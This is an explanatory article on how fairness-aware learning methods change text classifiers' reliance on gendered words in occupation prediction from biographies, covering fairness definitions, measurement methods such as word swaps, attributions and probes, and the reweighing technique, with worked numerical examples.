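# How fairness-aware learning methods change a text classifier's dependence on gendered words

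## Occupation prediction from biographies, and what a fair classifier is asked to do

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, picking up whatever patterns in the wording help predict the labels. Some of those patterns involve gender. If most of the nurses in the examples are women, the classifier learns to treat the word "she" as evidence that a text describes a nurse. Fairness-aware learning methods train or adjust a classifier so that its decisions or errors are more equal across groups such as women and men. How they change the classifier's use of words like "she" is a separate and less obvious question.

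Researchers have studied how fairness-aware learning changes a classifier's dependence on gendered words mostly through one task, predicting a person's occupation from a short online biography. Recruiters search personal web pages for candidates, and many of those pages do not list an occupation in a structured form, so a classifier's prediction affects who appears in the results. A surgeon misclassified as a nurse will be missing from a search for surgeons.

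### The Bias in Bios dataset

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, built the dataset behind most of this work. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for English lines that open with a name, then "is a" or "is an", then an occupation title. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations and removed duplicates, which left 397,340 biographies, ranging from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. They took the correct label from each biography's opening sentence, then cut that sentence so that a classifier has to predict the occupation from the rest, typically about seventy words on degrees, employers, interests and family. They inferred gender from the pronouns, treating "he" or "she" as a likely self-description because people usually write such texts themselves or have someone close to them do it. They acknowledged that a two-way split erases people who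 fit neither category.

The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on 65% of the biographies and tested them on another 25%. The first used the list of words in each text, the second used averaged word embeddings (strings of numbers that place words of similar use close together), and the third was a recurrent neural network, which reads the words in order. For every occupation, they computed the true-positive-rate gap, which is the share of women in that occupation whom the classifier labels correctly minus the same share for men. The word-list classifier correctly labelled 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones, a gap of −16.5 percentage points.

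Across the 28 occupations, the correlation between these gaps and the percentage of women was 0.85 for the word-list classifier, 0.86 for the embeddings and 0.82 for the neural network. The true positive rate is lower for whichever gender is scarcer in an occupation, which makes an existing imbalance larger. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of the surgeons the classifier correctly identified. The second figure is 14.6% multiplied by the true positive rate for female surgeons and divided by the rate for all surgeons (about 68.6%). In simulations where the people identified in one round became the candidates for the next, the imbalance grew each round.

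An obvious remedy is to delete the words that reveal gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed each subject's first name along with "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms", and retrained the classifiers. Overall accuracy stayed roughly the same and the gaps shrank, but their correlations with gender imbalance only fell to between 0.71 and 0.74. In *What's in a Name?*, Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) ran a similar comparison with a simple one-layer network and found that the largest gap for any occupation fell from 51 points to 39.

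This is because the remaining text still contains clues to gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues drew a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each of 21 occupations and trained new classifiers to predict gender from the stripped biographies. The classifiers were right 65.5% of the time using word lists and 68.2% using the neural network, compared with 50% by chance. So many words are slightly associated with one gender that the team judged it infeasible to delete them all.

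### Words and their weights

The word-list classifier is the easiest of the three to inspect. Its input is a "bag of words", which ignores word order and records only which words occur. Each word in the vocabulary has its own entry x, equal to 1 if the biography contains the word and 0 if it does not. Logistic regression gives each word a coefficient β, adds up the coefficients of the words present, and adds a constant b:

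z = b + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) then turns the sum into a probability. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained one such model for each of 28 occupations to separate that occupation from all the others.

A word's coefficient is the amount by which z, the logarithm of the odds, changes when the word is present and every other word stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the surgeon model gives "she" a coefficient of −0.7. Since e^(−0.7) is about 0.5, the word halves the odds. A biography that would get a probability of 0.60 without it (odds of 1.5) gets 0.43 with it (odds of 0.75). If the classifier predicts "surgeon" at 0.5 and above, that one pronoun reverses the decision. The negative sign is realistic, since in the network that Romanov and colleagues trained, "she" and "her" had large negative weights for surgeon and "he" had a positive one.

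Cheng and Mackey (2021) point out in *Social Norm Bias* that coefficients are limited because each describes one word with the rest of the text held fixed, while two or more words may also matter jointly. Biographies rarely indicate gender with only one word. "She" usually appears with "her", and the model can spread the same signal over both.

Two kinds of words can carry that signal. Explicit gender markers, such as "she", "his" and "Mrs", state a gender directly. "Mother", "husband" and "female" do too, although they may refer to someone other than the subject of the biography. These last three were not on the list of deleted words, and they were among the words the neural network relied on most when it guessed gender from the stripped texts. Gender-correlated words appear more often in texts about one gender without stating it. Cheng and Mackey found "romance" and "loves" among the words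 that influenced both their occupation classifiers and a model of gender. Romanov and colleagues give the example of "softball", which is no reason to think someone is less likely to be a software engineer. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a survey by Caton and Haas (2020), lists keywords in CVs among the known stand-ins for gender.

"Gendered words" will mean both sorts. A classifier's dependence on them is how much its output changes with the gendered words in a text, other things equal. Some of this dependence is defensible. Cheng and Mackey note that "computer" leans slightly masculine in the biographies, but nobody would call a classifier discriminatory for using that word to recognise software engineers. Dependence on "she" is much harder to defend.

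### What counts as equal

Group fairness definitions compare rates between groups. In an example with invented counts, a classifier labels each of 200 biographies of women and 200 of men as "surgeon" or "not surgeon".

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Actual surgeons | 40 | 100 |
| Surgeons labelled "surgeon" | 24 | 80 |
| Non-surgeons labelled "surgeon" | 8 of 160 | 10 of 100 |
| Share of all biographies labelled "surgeon" | 16% | 45% |
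| True positive rate | 60% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 10% |

Demographic parity requires the share of positive predictions to be the same in every group. If Ŷ is the prediction, Y the truth and A the group, the condition is P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man). The classifier here fails it by 29 percentage points, because it makes positive predictions for 16% of women and 45% of men. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) describes the condition as a stronger version of the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, under which every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate.

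Equalized odds requires women and men to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man, Y = y), both for y = 1 (surgeons) and for y = 0 (everyone else). In the table, the true positive rates differ by 20 points and the false positive rates by 5, so the classifier fails both requirements. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed this criterion and a weaker one, equal opportunity, which compares only the true positive rates.

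The example illustrates their case against demographic parity. A perfect classifier would label 20% of the women and 50% of the men as surgeons, because those are the true shares, so it would satisfy equalized odds but fail demographic parity. To satisfy demographic parity at the men's current rate of 45%, the classifier would have to label 90 women as surgeons when only 40 are. Demographic parity also permits careful selection in one group and random selection in the other, provided the same share of each group is selected. Suppose that, after retraining, the classifier labels 32 of the 40 female surgeons and 16 of the 160 other women as surgeons. Equalized odds then holds exactly, because these rates match the men's 80% and 10%, but the classifier still labels 24% of the women and 45% of the men as surgeons.

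The same caution applies to recent figures for language models. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, Kher, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 30,000 of the biographies to 16 small open models, with the list of occupations but no training examples. For each model, they measured how much the distribution of predicted occupations differed between women and men. In 15 of the 16, the difference was between 20.7% and 28.7%, where 0% would mean identical distributions. The most accurate model, Gemma2-9B, chose the right occupation 74.6% of the time and had a difference of 23.5%. Part of this difference arises because the women and men in the data hold different jobs, and the measure cannot separate that part from error.

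With 28 occupations there are 28 true-positive-rate gaps, and a plain average would let them cancel. Romanov and colleagues therefore used the root mean square, which squares the gaps g, averages the squares and takes the root:

RMS gap = √[(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²) / n]

If the gap is −0.20 for surgeons, +0.10 for nurses and 0 for teachers, the plain average is about −0.03, which looks harmless. The RMS gap, chosen to give large gaps more weight, is √(0.05 / 3), or about 0.13. Deleting names and pronouns reduced the RMS gap of their unmodified classifier from 0.173 to 0.111, which is still nearly two thirds of the original.

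Gaps that favor women in some occupations and men in others also offset each other in practice. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports that the language model Llama 3.1, before any correction, classified 76.4% of the women and 69.2% of the men correctly on a reduced version of the dataset. Women had an overall advantage of 7.2 points, but the RMS gap across occupations was 28.5 points. Because the RMS gap measures only differences in true positive rates, a classifier can have an RMS gap of zero and still fail equalized odds or demographic parity.

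### Before, during and after training

Caton and Haas sort fairness methods by when they intervene, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still uses this as the standard division.

Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by giving some examples more weight or editing the text, before an ordinary learning algorithm runs on it. It works with almost any model, but often comes with no strong guarantee about how much accuracy the model will lose. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), a study of GitHub projects, found that pre-processing was more common than post-processing, appearing in 37.9% of the projects compared with 17.2%.

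In-processing changes how the classifier is trained, usually by adding a fairness term or constraint to the training objective. Accuracy and fairness then trade off directly against each other. This requires the ability to alter the training procedure, which is often impossible with a purchased system.

Post-processing keeps a trained classifier's score for each biography but changes the decision thresholds by group. For equal opportunity, the thresholds for women and men are chosen so that both groups have the same true positive rate. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, and Hardt and colleagues show that this can require choosing at random between thresholds for some people. The final decision depends only on the score and the person's group. The system therefore needs each person's gender when it makes a prediction, which Agarwal and colleagues count as a drawback because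 that information might not be available. Using it in employment may also be unlawful.

In the surgeon model where "she" halves the odds, lowering the women's threshold from one half to one third (from odds of 1 to odds of 0.5) almost exactly cancels the penalty for "she" in the decisions. The coefficient is still −0.7. If "mother" also has a negative coefficient, a surgeon who mentions being a mother still ranks below an otherwise identical woman who does not.

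### Equal averages, unspecified words

All these definitions depend only on the joint distribution of prediction, truth and group, and post-processing is the plainest case. Hardt and colleagues call their criterion "oblivious" for this reason. It does not include the words of the biography or how the classifier combines them. They chose this deliberately, because judging individual features would require subjective interpretation or assumptions about cause and effect, and because outsiders often cannot inspect a classifier's inner workings. Two classifiers with the same table of rates are therefore equally fair by such a criterion, even if one ignores "she" and the other gives it a large weight.

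The original Bias in Bios experiments already contain signs that a classifier's dependence on gendered words need not match its gender gaps. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies and swapped gender markers, such as "she" for "he". This changed 5.5% of predictions for the word-list classifier, 12.2% for the one using embeddings and 4.6% for the neural network, although the gaps of all three tracked gender imbalance about equally closely. They also found that the neural network put weight on the word "women" even in occupations with little or no gap, and noted that using gender information does not necessarily produce a gap.

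A constraint on group rates only constrains averages. Suppose a method has to raise the true positive rate of women surgeons by 16 points. It could shrink the penalty on "she", or it could keep that penalty and add a reward for some other word that is common in women's biographies. Either could produce the same average, but the second would not help women whose biographies lack that word. Cheng and Mackey found that classifiers with equal group results can still favour, among women, those whose biographies follow the norms of a male-dominated occupation, a pattern they call social norm bias. The fairness definitions do not determine which route a method takes, so we have to measure how much "she", "mother" and "romance" still move the trained classifiers' predictions once the rates for women and men agree.

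## Ways to measure how much a classifier depends on gendered words

The quickest way to measure how much a classifier built on word lists depends on gendered words is to read its coefficients for words such as "she", "mother" and "romance". Many classifiers don't have a coefficient for each word, and coefficients can be misleading even when they exist. Researchers also rewrite texts and record the change in score, divide a prediction among the words, search a model's internal representation for information about gender, or compare the scores of people of the same gender. These methods can give conflicting results for the same classifier.

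### Coefficients and word weights

Because gendered words usually occur together, one coefficient can understate their joint effect. Suppose a model that predicts whether a biography is a surgeon's has coefficients of −0.4 for "she", −0.3 for "her", +0.2 for "he" and +0.1 for "his". Changing "she" and "her" to "he" and "his" in a biography raises the log-odds by 1.0, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7, much more than the coefficient of "she" alone suggests. If "she" and "her" always occurred together, retraining could also shift weight from "she" to "her" without changing any predictions, and anyone who checked only "she" would wrongly conclude that the model had become less dependent on gendered words.

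A classifier that uses averaged embeddings has a coefficient for each position in the embedding and none for individual words. Cheng and Mackey recover a weight for each word w by cosine similarity:

β_w = (e_w · W_c) / (|e_w| |W_c|)

Here e_w is the word's embedding and W_c is the list of coefficients for occupation c. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and the bars mean vector length. The result lies between −1 and 1, and is positive when the word points towards the occupation and negative when it points away.

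Dividing by the lengths discards information about size. If W_c is (2, 0), words with embeddings (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8) both have a cosine of 0.6. In a seventy-word biography, however, the first adds 6/70, or about 0.086, to the log-odds, while the second adds only 1.2/70, or about 0.017. Cosines can show which gendered words point towards an occupation, but not how much each word changes the odds.

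Cheng and Mackey plot each word's weight in the occupation classifier against its weight in a model that predicts gender, to find the words that matter for both. A word far from both axes influences both models. They could not do this for the language model BERT, which computes a new representation of each word from the surrounding sentence, so its words have no fixed weights to plot.

### Swapping gendered words

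A more direct test is to change the gendered words and run the classifier again. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, developed this test for classifiers that detect toxic comments. Their unmodified classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%.

A classifier satisfies counterfactual token fairness if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every x′ in Φ(x), where f(x) is the score of text x, Φ(x) is the set of versions of x with one identity word exchanged for another, and ε is a small tolerance. The gap for one text is the average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over its rewritten versions, and the gap for a dataset is the average over its texts. On short non-toxic comments, the unmodified classifier had a gap of 0.140. A biography rewritten from "she" to "he" has only one alternative version,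 so its gap is the difference between the two scores.

Changing only the gendered words in a text and measuring how the classifier's output changes comes closest to the definition of dependence. This method also works when the researcher can only query the classifier, and it captures the joint effect of "she" and "her".

A word-swap test measures a classifier's dependence only on the words it swaps. Garg and colleagues replaced 35 identity terms with a single placeholder, which reduced the gap, the change in the classifier's output when terms are swapped, to zero for those terms. For terms outside that list, the gap was 0.090, compared with 0.091 for the unmodified classifier. Similarly, a classifier can pass a test that swaps only pronouns while relying heavily on other words associated with gender, such as "romance".

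Some swaps also change what a text means. Garg and colleagues argue that "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" need not get equal scores, because only the first is an insult. In a biography, changing "women's health" to "men's health" may change the occupation described from gynaecologist to urologist, and the classifier ought to respond to that.

The size of a gap in probability depends on the starting score. The coefficient of −0.7 for "she", which cut a probability of 0.60 by 17 points, would cut one of 0.98 by only 2. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* by measuring the change in log-odds. In an experiment on biographies of attorneys and paralegals, they created two versions of each text, one for each gender, and averaged the shift between them. They treat an average below 0.5 as a weak dependence.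 Because the shifts keep their signs, the average could be zero for a classifier that scores "she" higher in half the texts and "he" higher in the other half. Averaging absolute values, as Garg and colleagues do, prevents that but loses the direction. Counting changed decisions is cruder because it misses any shift that does not cross the threshold.

Reversing the gender in an English text takes more than replacing each word with a fixed counterpart, because "her" sometimes becomes "him" and sometimes "his". Matton and colleagues used the language model Claude Opus to edit the biographies, and their theory assumes that each edit changes only gender. *Matriarchy Classics* (2026), a project that reverses gender in classic novels, gives reason to check this assumption. Language models asked to swap only the gendered words changed character names inconsistently and missed some gendered nouns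 for clothing, and the project then switched to a mainly rule-based program.

A classifier can show only a small gap on a swap test and still make far more mistakes on biographies of women than on biographies of men. This is because the test compares the classifier's two scores with each other and never with the true occupation.

### Attribution scores and prediction sensitivity

Attribution methods assign each word in a text a share of a single prediction, so they work even for a word like "romance", which has no masculine counterpart to swap in.

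SHAP, a widely used family of attribution methods, uses the Shapley value from game theory. The calculation starts with every word masked, restores the words one at a time, and records how much each one changes the score. A word's attribution is its average change over all possible orders. Suppose a text contains both "she" and "her", and its surgeon score is 0.8 without them but 0.5 if either is present. Deleting "she" alone has no effect, because "her" is still there. In the Shapley calculation, whichever word is restored first lowers the score by 0.3 and the other changes nothing, so each receives −0.15. A seventy-word text has far too many orders to try, so KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of masked texts. The results depend partly on what replaces a masked word, and the classifier may behave oddly when many words are masked.

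Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with a neural network's output score and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer down to the words. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 2 and received 3 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get relevances of 1.5 and 0.5. This is much quicker than trying many masked texts, but it requires access to the network, and different rules for dividing the score produce different attributions.

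*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested how well attributions agree with swap tests. The researchers applied 16 attribution variants, including KernelSHAP but not layer-wise relevance propagation, to hate-speech classifiers. For each comment, they compared the largest attribution on any word naming a race, gender or religion with how much the prediction changed when they swapped the group. Within a single model, some variants were good at identifying the predictions that changed most. When the researchers ranked one language model's predictions on race-related comments by a gradient-based attribution, swapping the group changed the top half by an average of 5.02 percentage points and the bottom half by 0.09.

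Attribution methods were much worse at comparing models. None could consistently match a swap test on a validation set at ranking models from most to least fair. Wang and colleagues suggest that training a model to be fairer may change how its attributions behave, which would be a serious problem when comparing a classifier before and after fairness-aware training. They also note from earlier work that developers can train a model to give sensitive words low attributions while its predictions stay biased. *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models* (2022) had already identified inferring systematic bias from explanations of single predictions as an open problem.

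Explanations that look sensible cannot replace these tests. In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) used biographies and human-rights cases to compare models' explanations with the words that human annotators had marked as good reasons. How well a model's explanations matched the human ones was unrelated to how fair the model was.

A related measure starts from slopes. Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, define accumulated prediction sensitivity as

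P = wᵀJv

J is a table with a row for each occupation k and a column for each input i. Each entry, |∂f_k/∂x_i|, is the size of the change in the probability of occupation k per small change in input i. The weights w average over occupations, the weights v set how much each input counts as gendered, and each set adds up to 1. The real inputs are the numbers in the word embeddings, but this example uses one input per word for simplicity. Suppose the entries, averaged over occupations, are 0.2 for "she", 0.3 for "ward" and 0.1 for "patients". If v is 0.9, 0.1 and 0, then P = (0.9 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.3) + (0 × 0.1) = 0.21.

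Krishna and colleagues set v using either a list of gendered words or a second model trained to predict gender. When they use the model, they give more weight to words that affect it more. This lets the measure include words such as "social", which no list of gendered words would contain.

To test prediction sensitivity, researchers asked crowd workers whether the occupations predicted for 900 misclassified biographies looked biased. A swap measure correlated with these judgements at 0.326. The correlation for prediction sensitivity was 0.34 using the word list, 0.397 using the gender model, and 0.441 when the weights were also multiplied by the word embeddings. The workers saw only a biography and a predicted occupation, and agreed with one another only moderately. The correlations therefore show how well each measure matches people's impressions of bias, not how well it captures the classifier's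 actual dependence on gendered words.

A slope describes the effect of only a very small change in the input. For a logistic model, the slope equals βp(1 − p), so a confident classifier can look insensitive. With a coefficient of −0.7, the slope's magnitude is 0.175 when the probability is 0.5 but only 0.007 when it is 0.99. Krishna and colleagues caution that the absolute value of P is hard to interpret and recommend using P only to compare models with the same inputs and labels.

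### Probes: encoding is not use

All the measures so far concern the classifier's output. A probe examines its internal representation, the numbers that a neural network computes from a text before choosing an occupation. The researcher freezes the network, collects these numbers for many biographies and trains a small classifier to predict gender from them. If the small classifier succeeds, the representation encodes gender, though the occupation classifier may not use that information.

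A representation might consist of two numbers, where h₁ reflects surgical experience and h₂ is 1 for women and 0 for men. If the final layer computes z = 2h₁ + 0h₂, a probe can predict gender perfectly from h₂, but changing h₂ doesn't affect any prediction the classifier makes.

Probes can detect information that a trained network did not need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still identified the tense of new sentences from one model's representation with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a model trained on the same amount of unrestricted data. Much of this accuracy came from word embeddings trained beforehand on other text. When the embeddings started from random values, accuracy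 fell to about 61% for both models, still above the 50% expected from guessing. In an artificial task, the probe could also detect a letter that had been inserted at random into half of the strings.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test whether a model uses a property by removing it from the model's representations and measuring how the predictions change. They train a linear probe to predict the property, delete the direction the probe relied on, and repeat until no new linear probe does better than guessing. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions. In BERT, a probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but removing that information left BERT's accuracy at predicting words at about 94%. Removing parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) cut it from 94% to 62%, while removing random directions cut it only to 90%. Across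 six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt BERT's predictions.

A removal test can also miss a dependence. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) reports that a model's performance barely changed even when the removal procedure targeted the correct answer. This probably happened because the representation held the same information in many places and the procedure removed too little of it. A probe's accuracy may also reflect patterns that the probe itself learned. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a safeguard by Hewitt and Liang, who also train the probe on random labels, one for each distinct word, and subtract its accuracy on those labels from its accuracy on the real property.

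A probe is more informative when it fails to find gender than when it succeeds. If even a powerful probe cannot recover gender, the final layer has little gender information to use. Gender information that a classifier encodes but ignores may also affect its predictions later. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, found biography classifiers whose gender gaps had shrunk although probes could still extract gender easily. Retraining only the final layer brought much of the bias back. This is like changing the weight on h₂ from 0 to −1 in the two-number example.

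### Social norm bias

Social norm bias is a difference among people of the same gender, so measuring it requires a score for how feminine each biography reads. Cheng and Mackey delete names, pronouns and titles, then train a logistic regression on averaged word embeddings to predict whether the biography originally used "she" or "he". The gender-norm score G(x) is the predicted probability of "she". They weight the training examples so that women and men count equally within each occupation, because if most nurses in the data are women, the scorer could learn to recognise nurses. In an occupation with 100 women and 300 men, each woman gets a weight of 1 and each man 1/3. The scorer predicts the original pronoun correctly 68% of the time.

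For each occupation c, they take only the biographies of people in that occupation that used "she". They then compute r_c, Spearman's rank correlation between G(x) and the classifier's score for that occupation. Spearman's correlation ignores the sizes of the scores and compares their order. It runs from −1, when the two orders are opposite, to 1, when they are the same. Here are five women surgeons, with invented scores and rank 1 as the lowest:

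| Biography | Gender-norm score | Rank | Surgeon score | Rank | Difference in rank, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1 | 0.90 | 5 | −4 |
| B | 0.45 | 2 | 0.70 | 3 | −1 |
| C | 0.55 | 3 | 0.75 | 4 | −1 |
| D | 0.70 | 4 | 0.40 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 0.80 | 5 | 0.55 | 2 | 3 |

With no ties, the formula is r = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]. The squared differences add up to 36 and n is 5, so r_c = 1 − 216/120 = −0.8, which means the more feminine biographies tend to get lower surgeon scores. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier misses D. Lowering the threshold for women to 0.35 would identify all five, but r_c would still be −0.8 because the order of the scores would not change.

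To summarise all 28 occupations, Cheng and Mackey compute a second Spearman correlation, ρ, between r_c and p_c, the share of biographies in each occupation that use "she". A high ρ means that r_c tends to be lowest where men dominate and highest where women do, so the classifier tends to favour biographies that fit the majority gender's norms. With five occupations and invented numbers:

| Occupation | Share of women, p_c | r_c | Rank of r_c | r_c halved | Rank after halving |
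|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 15% | −0.80 | 1 | −0.40 | 1 |
| Architect | 25% | −0.20 | 3 | −0.10 | 3 |
| Professor | 45% | −0.30 | 2 | −0.15 | 2 |
| Teacher | 60% | 0.10 | 4 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Nurse | 90% | 0.40 | 5 | 0.20 | 5 |

The ranks of p_c are 1 to 5 from top to bottom. Only architect and professor are out of order, by one place each, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Halving every r_c doesn't change the ranks, so ρ stays at 0.9. A fairness method could therefore weaken the association in every occupation without changing ρ. It could also lower ρ by changing the order of the occupations while leaving large correlations in individual ones. Measuring the strength of the bias requires looking at the r_c values themselves.

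### Legitimate cues and task-irrelevant words

A negative r_c for software engineers may come from a legitimate cue for the job, such as the word "computer". The gender-norm scorer gives this word a slightly masculine weight of 0.124. Mentioning computers in a woman's biography therefore tends to lower its femininity score slightly while greatly raising the classifier's predicted probability that she is a software engineer, which is enough to lower r_c.

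Cheng and Mackey separate task-relevant words from task-irrelevant ones by comparing people of the same gender. They count a word as relevant to an occupation if it appears significantly more often among women in that occupation than among other women, and likewise among men. "Computer" should easily count as relevant, since software engineers of either gender mention computers more than other people do. If 10% of men and 2% of women mention football, whatever their job, then 8.4% of biographies in an occupation that is 80% male will mention it, compared with 6% in an evenly split one. "Football" therefore looks like a clue to the occupation, but the difference disappears within each gender, so the word is task-irrelevant.

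They use a chi-squared test on every word for every occupation to check whether a difference in frequency is larger than chance would produce, and correct for the large number of tests. About 40% of words count as irrelevant to a given occupation. They then train a new gender-norm scorer for each occupation on only the irrelevant words and recompute r_c and ρ. These scorers are weaker, with an average accuracy of 0.61. The resulting values of ρ are generally smaller, but the broad pattern across occupations remains. The filter is strict by design and may discard some words that are not really relevant, so the restricted ρ may understate the bias. Because the filter relies only on statistics, it will also treat the words of a masculine style as relevant to an occupation if both women and men in that occupation write that way.

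### How far the social norm measure can be trusted

Cheng and Mackey tested whether the scorer captures gender norms people would recognise, using 600 words that students at US universities had rated from 1 (most feminine) to 5 (most masculine). The Spearman correlation between these ratings and the words' cosine weights in the scorer was 0.68, which coincidentally equals the scorer's accuracy. The average correlation for the scorers restricted to task-irrelevant words was 0.58.

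The agreement is good evidence for the scorer, though part of it may come from the easiest words on the list, such as "wife", "husband" and "princess", whose gender is obvious. The student ratings also date from 2004. The check covers only the gender-norm scores, so it does not show why a classifier's scores correlate with them.

That gap matters because r_c is a correlation, computed without changing any words in the biographies. Women surgeons whose biographies read as more feminine might also write less about surgery, and their scores would then be lower even if the classifier ignored every gendered word. The task-irrelevant version reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A swap test on "mother" would show directly whether that word changes the score, but it could not cover the hundreds of weak cues that the gender-norm score combines. Cheng and Mackey delete pronouns before training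 the occupation classifiers, so their results concern dependence on the words that remain, such as "mother" and "romance", and not on "she".

Different gender-norm scorers can be equally accurate and still rank biographies differently, so a classifier has no single correct value of ρ. Cheng and Mackey describe their method as a diagnostic for this reason. The scorer's errors will also tend to pull r_c towards zero, which makes a small value hard to interpret. For the 10,677 women professors, the word-list classifiers had an r_c of about 0.1, which was weak but clearly distinguishable from zero in so large a group.

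The measure is also based on the two-way division between "she" and "he". Cheng and Mackey searched for biographies with other pronouns, but only professors had enough for a calculation, with 21. In that group, more feminine biographies tended to get higher professor scores. The correlations were about 0.3, which could easily occur by chance in such a small sample.

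## Reweighing: balancing gender and label in the training data

Reweighing changes how much each training example counts so that gender and occupation become statistically independent in the training data. It does not change the biographies or their labels. Kamiran and Calders (2011) described the method in detail in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, and toolkits such as AIF360 include it.

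Reweighing removes the imbalance in the training data that makes "she" evidence for "nurse". The classifier may still use "she" afterward, depending on the other words in the biographies.

### The weights

Every example with gender a and label y gets the weight

w(a, y) = P(a) P(y) / P(a, y)

The numerator is the share of examples that would have this gender and label if the two were independent, and the denominator is the share that actually do. Combinations rarer than they would be under independence get a weight above 1, and more common ones get a weight below 1.

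Kamiran and Calders illustrate this with ten job applicants, five men and five women, of whom an employer accepted four men and two women. Half the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were accepted, so if gender and acceptance were independent, 30% of the applicants would be accepted women. The actual figure is 20%, so each accepted woman gets a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. The accepted men each get 0.75, the rejected women 0.67 and the one rejected man 2. In the weighted data, the acceptance rate is 60% for both genders.

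The table applies the same calculation to occupations, treating the 1,638 nurses and 1,280 surgeons in Brandl and colleagues' training set as the whole dataset. Its last two columns show a variant in which the weights make women and men count equally within each occupation. Cheng and Mackey used this variant for occupation classifiers and for their gender-norm scorer.

| | Number | Reweighing: weight | Reweighing: total | Variant: weight | Variant: total |
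|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male nurses | 152 | 4.59 | 697 | 1.00 | 152 |
| Female nurses | 1,486 | 0.63 | 941 | 0.10 | 152 |
| Male surgeons | 1,090 | 0.50 | 545 | 0.17 | 190 |
| Female surgeons | 190 | 3.87 | 735 | 1.00 | 190 |

During training, the algorithm multiplies each example's loss (a number that measures how wrong the prediction is) by the example's weight. A mistake on a male nurse adds about seven times as much to the total loss as the same mistake on a female nurse. Under reweighing, women make up 57% of both nurses and surgeons, the same as their share of the whole dataset. The totals are still 1,638 nurses and 1,280 surgeons.

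Cheng and Mackey's variant also makes gender independent of occupation, but it changes each occupation's total weight to twice the size of its smaller gender group. Nurses fall from 56% of the total weight to 44%, because there are fewer male nurses than female surgeons. That alone raises the log-odds of "surgeon" by about 0.47 for men's and women's biographies alike. Across 28 occupations, the variant most reduces the weight of those with the greatest gender imbalance.

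Kamiran and Calders tested their methods on tables of personal data, not on text. Their main dataset covered 48,842 people from a US census, and the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The share of high earners was 19.45 percentage points higher among men than among women. When a decision tree was trained on the unaltered data, the share predicted to be high earners was 16.48 points higher among men. Deleting the column for sex left this gap at 16.65 points, because other columns, such as one that recorded "husband" or "wife", gave the same information.

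Reweighing reduced this difference for several types of classifier and kept accuracy high, but it did somewhat worse than a related method, preferential sampling. For the decision tree, preferential sampling cut the difference from 16.48 to 3.32 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. For a classifier that predicts from the labels of the seven most similar people, it cut the difference from 17.93 points to 0.11. These results measure only demographic parity, not how much the classifiers still relied on columns that revealed a person's sex.

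### What reweighing does to gendered words

The effect is simplest for a word that is related to the label only through gender. In the earlier example, 10% of men and 2% of women mention "football", whatever their job. In the unweighted data, the word appears in 8.8% of the surgeons' biographies and 2.7% of the nurses', because most of the surgeons are men. After reweighing, it appears in 5.4% of both, so the word alone doesn't help a classifier tell surgeons from nurses.

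Real classifiers look at many words together, and then the coefficient of a gendered word need not reach zero. Bayes' rule shows why. For a person of gender a whose biography has other features x, the log-odds of the label are

log [P(y=1) / P(y=0)] + log [P(a | y=1) / P(a | y=0)] + log [P(x | a, y=1) / P(x | a, y=0)]

The second term compares how common the gender is among people with and without the label, and reweighing sets this term to zero. The third term compares how common the features are among people of that gender with and without the label. Reweighing leaves it unchanged, because everyone with the same gender and label gets the same weight. If the features are stronger evidence of the label for one gender than for the other, a classifier can still predict better by using gender.

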